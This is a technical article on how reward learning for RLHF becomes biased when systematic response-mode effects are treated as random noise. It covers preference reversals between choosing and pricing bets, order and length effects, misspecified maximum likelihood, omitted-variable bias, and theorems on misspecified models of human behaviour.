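# Bias in Inferred Rewards When Systematic Response-Mode Effects Are Treated as Random Noise

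## Response modes, random error and learned rewards

Reward learning means estimating a numerical reward function from human answers, which may be choices between options, ratings, prices, or demonstrations of a task. It is the first half of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's replies and then train the language model to score well on it. The method assumes that answers reflect what people value, with some error. Psychologists have had evidence since the early 1970s that answers also depend on the response mode, the form in which people must answer, such as choosing between two options, rating one, or naming a price. A response-mode effect is a consistent shift in the values people express when the response mode changes but the options stay the same.

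The best-known case comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). Students chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. One bet offered a likely, modest prize and the other an unlikely, large one. A student identified as M. K. chose the likely prize because it was "more sure to produce some points for me". When he priced the bet with the large prize on its own, he valued it above the bet he had chosen. He explained that his assessment changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

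Researchers call the bet with the likely prize the P-bet and the bet with the large prize the $-bet. In one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's pairs, the P-bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $-bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94. A standard reversal is choosing the P-bet but pricing the $-bet higher, as M. K. did, and a non-standard reversal is choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher. Anyone who answers a little carelessly will produce some of each, so Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, say the puzzle is why standard reversals are common while non-standard ones are rare.

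### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developer then looks for a reward function r that makes the recorded choices likely. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference of their rewards. Much of the reward-learning literature adds one parameter, β, and speaks of a Boltzmann-rational model:

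P(A over B) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

The rationality parameter β governs how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. When β = 1, the model is Bradley-Terry again. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) explains that the person picks at random when β = 0 and always takes the best option as β goes to infinity. It also notes that earlier work tended either to leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or to use the same value for every type of feedback.

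Suppose a person's reward is 2 for the P-bet and 1 for the $-bet, and β is 1. The rewards differ by 1, so the probability of choosing the P-bet is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The same difference gives 95% when β is 3 and 55% when β is 0.2.

Fitting runs the calculation backwards, from choices to rewards. If the person takes the P-bet in 73 choices out of 100, the learner estimates the difference between the two rewards as the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. Real data sets contain many thousands of pairs, most of which annotators see only once or a few times, so the learner instead searches for the reward function that maximises the summed log-probability of all the recorded choices. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning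 from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

Comparisons do not fully determine the reward. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every reward does not change the differences between them, so the predicted choices stay the same. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot separate how much a person cares from how prone they are to error.

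The formula allows for mistakes, since the person sometimes picks the option with the lower reward. But Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise and does not allow for bias.

### Fitting a reward to ratings and prices

For a price, the simplest model is a sum:

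stated price = true value + error

where the error has an average of zero. The learner then looks for the values that lie closest to the stated prices, for instance by least squares.

Ratings on a short scale need one more step, because a person who can only answer from 1 to 5 cannot report a value directly. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for learning one reward from several types of feedback, assumes that the rater forms an impression equal to the reward plus random judgement noise, then reports the category it falls in. If ψ(k) is the upper boundary of category k and F is the logistic curve, the probability of rating k for an item with reward R is F(ψ(k) − R) − F(ψ(k−1) − R). The boundaries need not be evenly spaced, so the model can accommodate raters who rarely give the top mark. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026)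 instead treats each rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary one. The model learns the imaginary item's score, a baseline common to all ratings, from the data.

Both these models assume that the same reward underlies comparisons and ratings. The category boundaries or the baseline can account for a tendency to rate everything generously, but neither model has a term that would let the act of rating raise one option relative to another, as the pricing task seems to have done to M. K.'s $-bet.

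Language-model developers use several response modes. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, shows interfaces that ask for a thumbs up or down, a choice with the option of a tie, or a position on an eight-point scale that forces the annotator to favour one reply. In practice, he reports, almost everyone reduces the answers to pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply, fits the Bradley-Terry model to those pairs, and keeps ratings separately. Using the same model for all the answers does not remove the effect of the response mode used to collect them.

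### Random error and directional effects

Random error is a deviation from a person's underlying value that averages to zero over repetitions. Suppose a bet is worth $4 to someone, and the prices they state scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of $2. A single price is an imprecise estimate of the bet's value, but the average of 100 independent prices has a standard error of only 20 cents. Now suppose the pricing task also adds $3.50 every time. The average of 100 prices will then be close to $7.50, again with a standard error of 20 cents. Repetition reduces the random error but not the directional effect, so the analyst becomes confident in an estimate that is about $3.50 too high. Asking 100 different people would not help if they all shared the effect.

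The $3.50 is plausible. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the $-bets and 7 cents below it for the P-bets. A person may reasonably value a bet at more or less than its expected value, but the gap between the two kinds of bet is large.

A learner that fits "true value plus zero-mean error" to such prices has a misspecified model, meaning that the process it assumes differs from the process that produced the answers. The obvious way to check for this is to examine the residuals, the differences between the observed answers and the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts a 73% chance of the P-bet, with that choice coded as 1 and the $-bet as 0. A choice of the P-bet then leaves a residual of 0.27, and a choice of the $-bet leaves −0.73. Over many choices these should cancel. If the residuals for some recognisable group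 of options consistently average above or below zero, that is a sign that the model has left something out.

How much harm a directional effect does depends on what it is attached to, which may be a feature of the option. Pricing seems to favour bets with large prizes, and an annotator might similarly favour long replies whatever they contain. Such an effect appears in every question about the option, and a learner with access to the feature will readily count the effect as part of the reward.

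Presentation order works differently, because its effect depends on where an option appears. If people tend to choose the option on the left, the experimenter can show each option there half of the time, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did with their pairs of bets. The tendency then favours neither option, although it still pulls the choice rates somewhat towards 50%, much as additional noise would. Without that precaution, the inferred reward for an option shown more often on the left is inflated by its position.

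Finally, a response mode may shift every answer by the same amount, as when a rater gives everything one point too many. This cannot put two options in the wrong order, and Fageot and colleagues include a baseline partly to deal with it. The shift matters when someone needs the absolute level, for example to decide whether an option is worth its cost, or when a learner pools prices with other answers and has no separate baseline for them. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, found that people overvalued all the bets when they priced them. The same data also showed preference reversals, which an equal upward shift could not have produced, so pricing must have raised the values of the $-bets more than those of the P-bets.

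### Why response modes may differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that, because the price and the prize are both sums of money, people who price an attractive bet start at the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of not winning it, but adjust too little. This hardly matters for a P-bet such as a 99% chance of $4, which needs almost no adjustment. A $-bet such as a one-in-three chance of $16 needs a large adjustment, so people price it too high. One student defended his price for a $-bet by saying it was less than half of the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, the student replied that he had not thought about the odds when he set the price, though he had looked at them when choosing.

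A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. People can compare the chances directly, and Loomes and Pogrebna describe the common view that they then give more attention to the chance of winning at least something, which favours the P-bet. The evidence about choices is weaker. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, the ratio of the two prizes correlated 0.55 with the number of people who priced the $-bet higher, but only −0.03 with the number who chose the P-bet. Choices correlated 0.82 with the possible losses. These results support the claim that people use different information when pricing and choosing. However, the chances of winning varied too little across the pairs to test whether they drive choices, and Lichtenstein and Slovic called the mechanisms of choice unclear.

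Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence about attention. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 30 people state selling prices for 120 bets and another 29 rank the same bets in groups of six, with no mention of money values. The pricing group looked relatively more at the money amounts and less at the probabilities than the ranking group did. Looking longer at a $-bet was modestly associated with overpricing it, but there was no such association for P-bets. Earlier experiments had found that when people rank bets instead of pricing them, which removes the money scale, non-standard reversals outnumber standard ones, the opposite of the pattern with pricing.

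Besides insufficient adjustment from the prize, another possible explanation for reversals is the difficulty of comparing a bet with a sum of money. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) attributes reversals to this difficulty and reports experiments in which they disappeared once the options were easier to compare with prices. The same happened with delayed payments, which have no chance of winning for people to focus on.

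### Whether there is one true value

The discussion of error so far has assumed that people have stable preferences, which their answers may measure wrongly. Researchers dispute this assumption. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) describe a long-standing view among researchers who study preference reversal that people have no stable preferences and instead construct them for each task. Other economists assume that preferences are stable and conclude that choices, prices or both measure them badly. O'Donoghue and colleagues add that even stable preferences can give different results in the two modes if each mode has its own random error and people differ from one another, so a gap between choices and prices does not by itself prove a directional effect.

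The participants also disagreed about their reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had produced standard reversals and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, as if correcting a mistake. Three changed an answer only after the experimenter showed how he could use their answers to take points from them repeatedly. Two refused to change either answer and insisted that both expressed their true feelings.

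In reward learning, the meaning of "bias" depends on this dispute. If a single value underlies all the response modes, a learned reward is biased when it departs from that value. Without such a value, rewards learned from prices and from choices can still differ, and someone has to decide which one the system should serve. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already warned that utilities inferred from bids or choices would probably vary with the response mode. In either case, a learner that treats this variation as random error will produce a single reward.

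The learned reward may also be wrong without any visible sign of trouble. When the data consist only of choices between two options, some difference in reward exactly reproduces any choice rate between 0 and 100%, excluding those endpoints. The residuals then average to zero whether the reward is right or wrong. We therefore need to find out how treating a directional effect as random error changes the learned reward, and whether the data can show that change.

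## What a reward estimate converges to when a directional effect is left out

In an invented example, a person values the P-bet at £7.50 and the $-bet at £7.00, so the true difference, P minus $, is £0.50. When she names prices, the pricing task adds £2 to the $-bet and nothing to the P-bet, and each price also has a random error with a standard deviation of £1. When she chooses, she follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with log-odds equal to the difference in pounds. These figures can be used to calculate what a learner would infer if its model had no term for the £2.

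Suppose the learner receives 100 pairs of prices and 100 choices, with averages equal to their expected values. The average price is £7.50 for the P-bet and £9.00 for the $-bet, a difference of −1.50. The difference between two prices has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the standard error of the average difference is √(2/100), or 0.14. She chooses the P-bet with probability s(0.5), or 62.2%, where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to that rate gives back +0.50, with a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.622 × 0.378), or 0.21. The prices therefore give the more precise estimate, but it has the wrong sign.

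### The limit of a wrong model

Most reward learners use maximum likelihood, picking the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied what happens when no parameter setting matches the process that generated the data. As the data grow, the estimate still converges to a definite value, the one that brings the model's predictions closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. White credited Berk and Huber with raising the question of convergence earlier.

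Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a lecture handout, gives a short version of the argument. Let g be the true distribution of an answer X, and f(X|θ) the distribution that the model predicts with parameters θ. As answers accumulate, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value under g, which splits into two parts:

E[log f(X|θ)] = E[log g(X)] − KL(g ‖ f(·|θ))

The first term on the right does not contain θ, so maximizing the left side is the same as minimizing the KL divergence. The result requires a unique minimum and some regularity conditions.

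The handout also works out the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance, which is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. If d is the learner's estimate of P minus $, the divergence for the price differences is (d + 1.5)²/4. This equals zero at d = −1.50, so the model reproduces the distribution of price differences perfectly. The only error is interpreting the mean of that distribution as a difference in value. KL divergence compares distributions of answers, so a perfect match does not guarantee that the parameters mean what the analyst takes them to mean. White likewise wrote that the limit may or may not be right for the particular parameters of interest.

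More data only narrows the interval around the wrong value. With 100 price pairs, the 95% interval runs from −1.78 to −1.22, and with 10,000 pairs it runs from −1.53 to −1.47.

White also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid when the model is wrong. The usual remedy is the sandwich estimator, which measures the variability of the estimate from the data without assuming that the model is correct. It can correct the width of a confidence interval but does not move its centre.

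### Ratings and prices

A learner that has to score new options describes them by features. Let φ be the list of an option's features, including a constant 1, and θ the weights that make up the true reward. Let z be some property that the response mode rewards, and b the size of that effect. Ratings or prices then follow

rating = θ·φ + b z + error

where the error averages to zero whatever the features are. A learner that ignores z looks for the weights t that minimise the expected squared gap between the ratings and t·φ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

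E[φφᵀ] t = E[φ × rating] = E[φφᵀ] θ + E[φz] b

and multiplying by the inverse of E[φφᵀ] gives the limit of the estimate:

t = θ + E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φz] b

Econometricians call the second term omitted-variable bias. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the result Cochran's formula and identifies a special case in work by Fisher from 1925. The expression E[φφᵀ]⁻¹E[φz] is the set of regression weights that best predicts z from the features. Each feature's estimated reward weight is therefore shifted by b times its weight in that regression. The bias also occurs in finite samples, since Dufour (1979) derived the same expression for the expected error in a sample of any size, treating the features as fixed.

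For the two bets, let the only feature besides the constant be D, which is 1 for a $-bet and 0 for a P-bet. The true weights are 7.50 on the constant and −0.50 on D. Pricing inflates the $-bets but not the P-bets, so z equals D, and the weight for predicting z from D is 1. The estimated weight on D therefore tends to −0.50 + 1 × 2 = +1.50, which matches the direct calculation.

Partial overlap can also bias the estimate. If pricing adds £2 to only half of the $-bets, perhaps those with the largest prizes, and the learner has no feature that distinguishes them, the weight for predicting z from D is 0.5 and the estimate tends to −0.50 + 0.5 × 2 = +0.50. The learner still ranks $-bets above P-bets, as it would whenever the effect applied to more than a quarter of the $-bets. This time the error is visible in the residuals. The learner predicts a price of £8.00 for every $-bet, but the inflated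 ones average £9.00 and the rest £7.00, so the residuals average +£1 in one group and −£1 in the other, though they still average zero across all $-bets.

The formula also gives the direction of the error. For a regression with one included and one omitted variable, lecture notes from Reed College state that the bias has the sign of the omitted variable's effect multiplied by the correlation between the two variables. If annotators overrate long replies and the learner cannot observe length, it gives too much weight to features that are common in long replies and too little to those common in short ones. With several features, the bias in each feature's weight depends on its association with the omitted variable after adjusting for the other features. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows this for a comparison of two groups, where the bias depends on how much the groups differ in the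 omitted variable after adjusting for the observed ones.

Adding length as a feature would remove the bias from the other weights, but the weight on length would then converge to its true value plus b. The developer would still have to decide how much of that weight to subtract.

Two kinds of effect do not bias the estimated weights. The first is a z that the features cannot predict at all. The weights still converge to their true values, but z adds scatter and widens the standard errors. The second is an equal shift for all options, which the learner's constant absorbs. If the learner has no constant, the shift can bias the weights. For example, suppose a feature equals 1, 2 or 3 equally often and has a true weight of 1, and a rater gives everything one point too many. Least squares without a constant then estimates the weight as 1.43.

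### Choices between two options

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the counterpart of White's result for comparisons. It proves that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between actual and predicted choice rates. The average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The paper also states that a reward function can reproduce every choice rate if and only if there is a positive function h such that the odds of choosing A over B equal h(A)/h(B) for every pair in the data. A directional effect has quite different consequences depending on whether it has this form.

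Suppose that the effect belongs to the option, so that it enters every comparison in which the option appears:

log-odds of A over B = [r(A) + b z(A)] − [r(B) + b z(B)]

The condition holds, with h equal to the exponential of r + bz. A learner that can score each option separately therefore converges to r + bz instead of r. It predicts all the choice rates correctly, so there is no systematic residual. If choosing rather than pricing had added 2 to the $-bet's score in our example, the person would take the P-bet only 18.2% of the time, and the learner would converge to a reward difference of −1.50.

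Comparing more bets would not expose the error. With a third bet worth £7.20, which the effect does not affect, the log-odds are +0.30 for the P-bet over the third bet and −1.80 for the third bet over the $-bet. Their sum, −1.50, equals the log-odds for the P-bet over the $-bet in the direct comparison, so the choices are as consistent as those of someone who really preferred the $-bet. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) gives the formal reason. When every option has its own score and the extra term is a difference between attributes of the two options, the data do not determine that term's coefficient. Separating r from bz requires information from outside the choices, such as a second response mode or a restriction on what r may depend on.

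An order effect differs because it favours a position. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) writes it as an extra term in the log-odds. If A's true reward exceeds B's by 1 and the option shown first gains 1, people choose A 88.1% of the time when it comes first (log-odds of 2) and 50% of the time when it comes second (log-odds of 0). Pooling equal numbers of answers from each order gives a choice rate of 69.0% for A, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into an estimated difference of ln(0.690/0.310), or 0.80.

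Counterbalancing therefore preserves the direction of the preference but not its size. With an order effect of 3 instead of 1, the fitted difference would be only 0.20. In least squares, omitting a variable that is unrelated to the features does not bias their coefficients. It does here because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so the average of two choice rates differs from the choice rate at the average log-odds. Frauen and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the log-odds of the two orders, which for an order effect of 1 gives (2 + 0)/2 = 1, the true difference. This requires knowing which option came first and estimating a separate choice rate for each order.

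The shrinkage is also slightly uneven. A difference of 2 between two options shrinks to 1.67, while two successive differences of 1 shrink to 0.80 each, or 1.60 in total. So no single set of scores can reproduce the pooled choice rates exactly, but the misfit is small and an analyst would need a lot of data to detect it.

If the experimenter does not counterbalance, the errors are larger. Yan simulated items with true scores between 0 and 1, compared each pair once, and always gave the advantage to the item with the lower number. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model counted this advantage as part of the items' scores. Its largest error rose rapidly with the size of the advantage and did not fall as the number of items grew, while a model with a term for the advantage stayed accurate. The second model could separate the advantage from the scores, even though no pair appeared in both orders, because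 the advantage does not add up across pairs as differences in scores do. If A gains 1 against B and B gains 1 against C, then A gains 1 against C, not 2.

The effect may also belong to the option while the reward function is too restricted to represent it. Suppose choosing adds 2 to the log-odds of only one of the two kinds of $-bet, both truly worth £7.00. People then take the P-bet 18.2% of the time against the inflated kind and 62.2% of the time against the other. A learner that must give both kinds the same reward can only match the average. If the two kinds appear equally often, the average is 40.2% and the fitted difference is −0.40. The reward absorbs enough of the effect to reverse the preference, and the rest remains as residuals of −0.22 against the inflated kind and +0.22 against the other. An analyst would find this pattern by grouping the residuals by size of prize, but not by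 looking only at their overall average.

The fitted difference also depends on the mix of comparisons. If the inflated kind made up 90% of the $-bets in the data, the difference would be −1.23. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how strong this dependence can be even when the choices contain no directional effect. The paper analyses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The trained model's probabilities still imply a reward for each reply, so DPO in effect fits a reward function from the limited family that the network can express.

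In one example, three replies have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The network has one parameter, α, and can express only rewards close to (α, −α, 0). If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies, the best fit matches the first reply's lead of 1 over the third, which sets α near 1. The second reply, the best of the three, then receives the lowest reward. If annotators compared all three pairs equally often, minimising the same weighted divergence would set α at about −0.43. The second reply would then receive the highest reward, but the third would receive a higher reward than the first.

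A similar average arises when the reward function is flexible but the developer has merged comparisons from different interfaces without recording which interface each came from. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls any such unrecorded influence hidden context and proves that the Bradley-Terry model then ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. If half of the comparisons come from an interface that adds 2 to the $-bet and half from a neutral one, people choose the P-bet 40.2% of the time overall, and the learner again arrives at −0.40, which reverses the true preference.

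### Pooling prices and choices

A learner that has both prices and choices might seem better placed, since the two disagree. Suppose it assumes that one difference d underlies both response modes and knows the true amount of random noise in each. With equal numbers of price pairs and choices, it converges to the d that minimises the sum of two divergences, (d + 1.5)²/4 for a price pair and the divergence between choice rates of 0.622 and s(d) for a choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives

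(d + 1.5)/2 = 0.622 − s(d)

The solution is d = −0.85, where both sides equal about 0.32. The table below compares it with the values each mode would give on its own.

| P minus $ | Divergence for prices | Divergence for choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 (true value) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.85 (pooled estimate) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| −1.50 (prices alone) | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The true value fits worst of the three. It matches the choices perfectly but would require the prices to be off by £2 on average, which is very unlikely if they contain only random error. Pooling 100 price pairs and 100 choices gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.12, smaller than for either mode alone, even though the two modes contradict each other. A system that acted on this estimate would pick the $-bet and lose 50p of true value each time.

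Larger samples in the same proportions leave the estimate at −0.85. The learner would need more than six choices for every price pair to get the sign right.

It might help to let the learner estimate how noisy the prices are. If V is the variance of the price differences, the best-fitting value for a given d is 2 + (d + 1.5)², because the learner counts its own systematic miss as additional scatter. The condition for d becomes

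(d + 1.5)/V = 0.622 − s(d)

and the solution is d = −0.73 with V = 2.59. The estimated standard deviation of a price difference has gone up from its true value of £1.41 to £1.61. The precise answer depends on how the learner models the noise. If it treats every price as a separate observation and fits one standard deviation to all of them, the estimate is about −0.80.

In both versions the larger noise term has lowered the weight of the prices, and the estimate has moved a little towards the choices. The bias within the prices is still £2, because the noise term widens the predicted range of prices without moving its centre. If someone set the standard deviation of a single price to £2 by hand, the estimate would be −0.17, and at £5 it would be +0.35. The sign changes at about £2.50, two and a half times the true noise. The estimate reaches +0.50 only when the prices have no weight, which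 means the learner also discards any accurate information they contain.

Estimating the noise in the choices as well makes the result worse. Suppose the learner keeps the true pricing noise but fits the rationality parameter β, which the calculations so far have set to 1. If d is negative, any positive β predicts that she takes the P-bet less than half of the time, but she takes it 62% of the time. The best value is therefore β = 0, which treats her choices as pure chance, so the prices alone determine the estimate of −1.50. A positive d with a high β would fit the choices better, but the fit to the prices would worsen by much more. If there were many options instead of two bets, all with a single β, the other comparisons would probably keep β above zero. Still, the two-bet case shows that a learner may assign the noise to the wrong response mode, because the likelihood is higher when the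 modes agree and includes no information about which of them is sound.

Published methods for pooling make similar assumptions. The model of Fageot and colleagues assumes that all answers are independent, given the options' scores and the common baseline for ratings. In our example, that baseline could account for the average inflation of £1, but the $-bet would still be valued £1 too high and the P-bet £1 too low. Their paper lists context effects and biases among the weaknesses of ratings.

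Fageot and colleagues tested their method under a wrong model by generating answers with uniformly distributed errors and fitting them as if the errors were Gaussian. With 100 items and up to 100,000 answers, the correlation between estimated and true scores still approached 1. This is good evidence that the shape of the random error matters little, but the simulated raters had no tendency to favour particular items. In another simulation, pooling ratings and comparisons by splitting the budget between them raised a correlation weighted towards the best items from about 0.6 to over 0.9, but the raters' errors were again all random.

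Changing one answer can provably move the scores by only a limited amount. This limit protects against a few careless or malicious raters. It offers little protection against a response-mode effect, which alters every rating of the affected options, so the number of altered answers grows with the data set.

Removing the bias requires a term for the effect. If the learner lets pricing add an unknown amount b to the $-bet, the expected price difference becomes d − b. The choices then determine d = +0.50, the prices determine b = 2.00 with a standard error of 0.25, and both sets of answers fit perfectly. The fit would be just as good if the analyst put the extra term into the choices instead, but the learner would then conclude that d = −1.50 and that choosing adds 2 to the log-odds of the P-bet. The answers show only that the two modes differ by £2, so the analyst has to assume which mode carries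 the error.

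## General theorems on wrong models of human behaviour

The calculations with two bets assumed a single effect of known size. Several papers examine more generally whether a slightly wrong model of human behaviour leads to a slightly wrong inferred reward or a badly wrong one. Most of them study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a person's reward from their actions in a task. They describe behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Choosing between two bets is the simplest case, with one situation and two actions. Naming a price also involves one situation, but with a continuous range of possible actions. The theorems therefore apply to response modes too, although the papers mostly address other biases, such as short-sightedness.

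### How a nearly correct model can fail

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure the learner's error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measure the behaviour model's error as the KL divergence between the person's actual policy and the policy the model predicts for the same reward.

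The discouraging result, Theorem 2, concerns tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any data set and any small number ε, there could be a person whose policy stays within a KL divergence of ε from the model in every situation, but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The theorem's lower bound on the squared error is half the squared diameter of the parameter space, where the diameter is the largest distance between any two parameter settings. This bound is too high. If there is one parameter between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed 0.25, while half the squared diameter is 0.5. The proof does support a bound of a quarter of the squared diameter, which is still a very large error.

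The proof constructs a person to fit the recorded data. This person behaves exactly as the model predicts under every reward except one, which is far from the learner's estimate. Under that reward, the person strongly favours actions within tiny intervals around the recorded ones. The intervals can be arbitrarily narrow, so they contain very little probability in total and the KL divergence stays below ε. But the recorded actions are now the person's most likely ones under the distant reward, and a learner who knew this would infer that reward.

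In the paper's example, each action is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher θ makes higher actions more rewarding. The learner sees a single action of 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. The true θ is close to 0, but people with θ below 0.001 overweight a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in practice, since the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. By contrast, the response-mode effect of pricing seems to inflate $-bets for people with many different valuations, whichever prices end up in the data set.

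### A bound on the size of the error

The encouraging result, Theorem 3, requires the policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the log-probability of any action against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, where c is a positive constant. The theorem then states that

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

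where the average runs over the situations the person actually encounters, and the divergence compares the actual policy with the model's prediction for the true reward.

In large samples, this follows from a short argument. Let K(θ) be the average KL divergence between actual behaviour and the model's prediction for parameters θ. By White's result, the learner converges to the θ that minimises K. Strong log-concavity makes K curve upwards by at least c, so K at the true parameters exceeds its minimum by at least c/2 times the squared error. Since the minimum cannot be negative, the squared error is at most 2/c times K at the true parameters. The published proof is longer, and its last step treats a quantity as a KL divergence even though the data do not come from the distribution this requires. The short argument avoids this problem and needs log-concavity only for the assumed model.

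We can test the bound on the prices from the earlier example, where the true difference between the P-bet and the $-bet was £0.50 and pricing added £2 to the $-bet. The difference between two prices has a variance of 2, so c is 1/2, and the KL divergence at the true difference is 1. The squared error is therefore at most 4 and the error at most £2, which is exactly the actual error. If pricing added only £0.20, the divergence would be 0.01, and the bound on the error and the actual error would both be £0.20.

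A constant addition to prices is a smooth effect, so Theorem 3 covers it. But the theorem gives little reassurance about a smooth effect as large as the overpricing of $-bets that Lichtenstein and Slovic observed.

The bound also doesn't give the direction of the error. An error of up to £2 around a true difference of +£0.50 could put the estimate anywhere between −£1.50 and +£2.50. We can work out that the estimate is −£1.50 only if we know which option the effect favours, as in the omitted-variable formula.

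For choices, the guarantee is weaker because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so c depends on how large the reward differences can be. If they lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105. Suppose that choosing adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the $-bet, which moves the inferred difference from 0.50 to 0. The KL divergence is then 0.031, and the error bound is 0.77, compared with an actual error of 0.50. If choosing adds 2 instead, the error bound is 2.79, which is uninformative because an estimate between −2 and 2 can be at most 2.50 away from the true value of 0.50.

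Log-concavity can also fail. Hong and colleagues explain that it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it does not become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. But they describe a small navigation task in which moving up is the best action when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

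### Tests with simulated and human players

For two biases, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence itself. If a person misjudges the probabilities of what will happen after an action, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the largest total error in those probabilities, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward received one step later relative to one received now. A similar formula covers short-sighted people, whose own discount factor is too low. Both bounds are very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the values in the paper's own gridworld experiments, the multiplier on Δ is 75,000. The experiments are therefore more informative about realistic errors than the formulas.

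In the gridworlds, which are small maps of squares, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal. A closer waypoint gave a reward of 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of such moves and others were short-sighted, but the learner assumed they had neither bias. On all three maps, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences produced small errors.

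Someone who underestimates the risk heads for the goal too readily, so the learner should overestimate the goal's reward. A short-sighted person settles for the waypoint, which should lead the learner to underestimate the goal's reward. Squared error doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

The other experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the player's actions. The simulated players either misjudged their engines' power or had not finished learning the game. The pattern was the same as in the gridworlds.

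To test with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues collected games from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's model blended the imitation policy with a near-optimal one. As the imitation policy's share increased, both the KL divergence and the error in the inferred position fell.

This is evidence that a better model of behaviour gives a better reward, but the test was favourable in two ways. Each new blend moved towards the human policy in every respect at once, whereas a developer might correct one bias and leave another. In the earlier example with pooled prices and choices, letting the learner estimate β improved the fit but moved the inferred difference further from the truth. The reward in each task also had only one unknown parameter, so no second feature, such as reply length,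 could absorb a bias.

### Which errors preserve the ranking of policies

Another approach is to ask whether the inferred reward would still lead to the right decisions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behaviour model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The learner assumes a function f, but the person's behaviour follows a different function g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under f. The model f is robust to g if this reward is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true reward is.

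How much error the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates depends on when two rewards count as equivalent. If they only need to have the same optimal policies, the model tolerates a wide range of errors. Skalse and Abate prove that it is then robust exactly when the person takes every action with positive probability and the best actions with the highest probability. A response-mode effect is harmless by this standard as long as it does not change which option people choose most often. If the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

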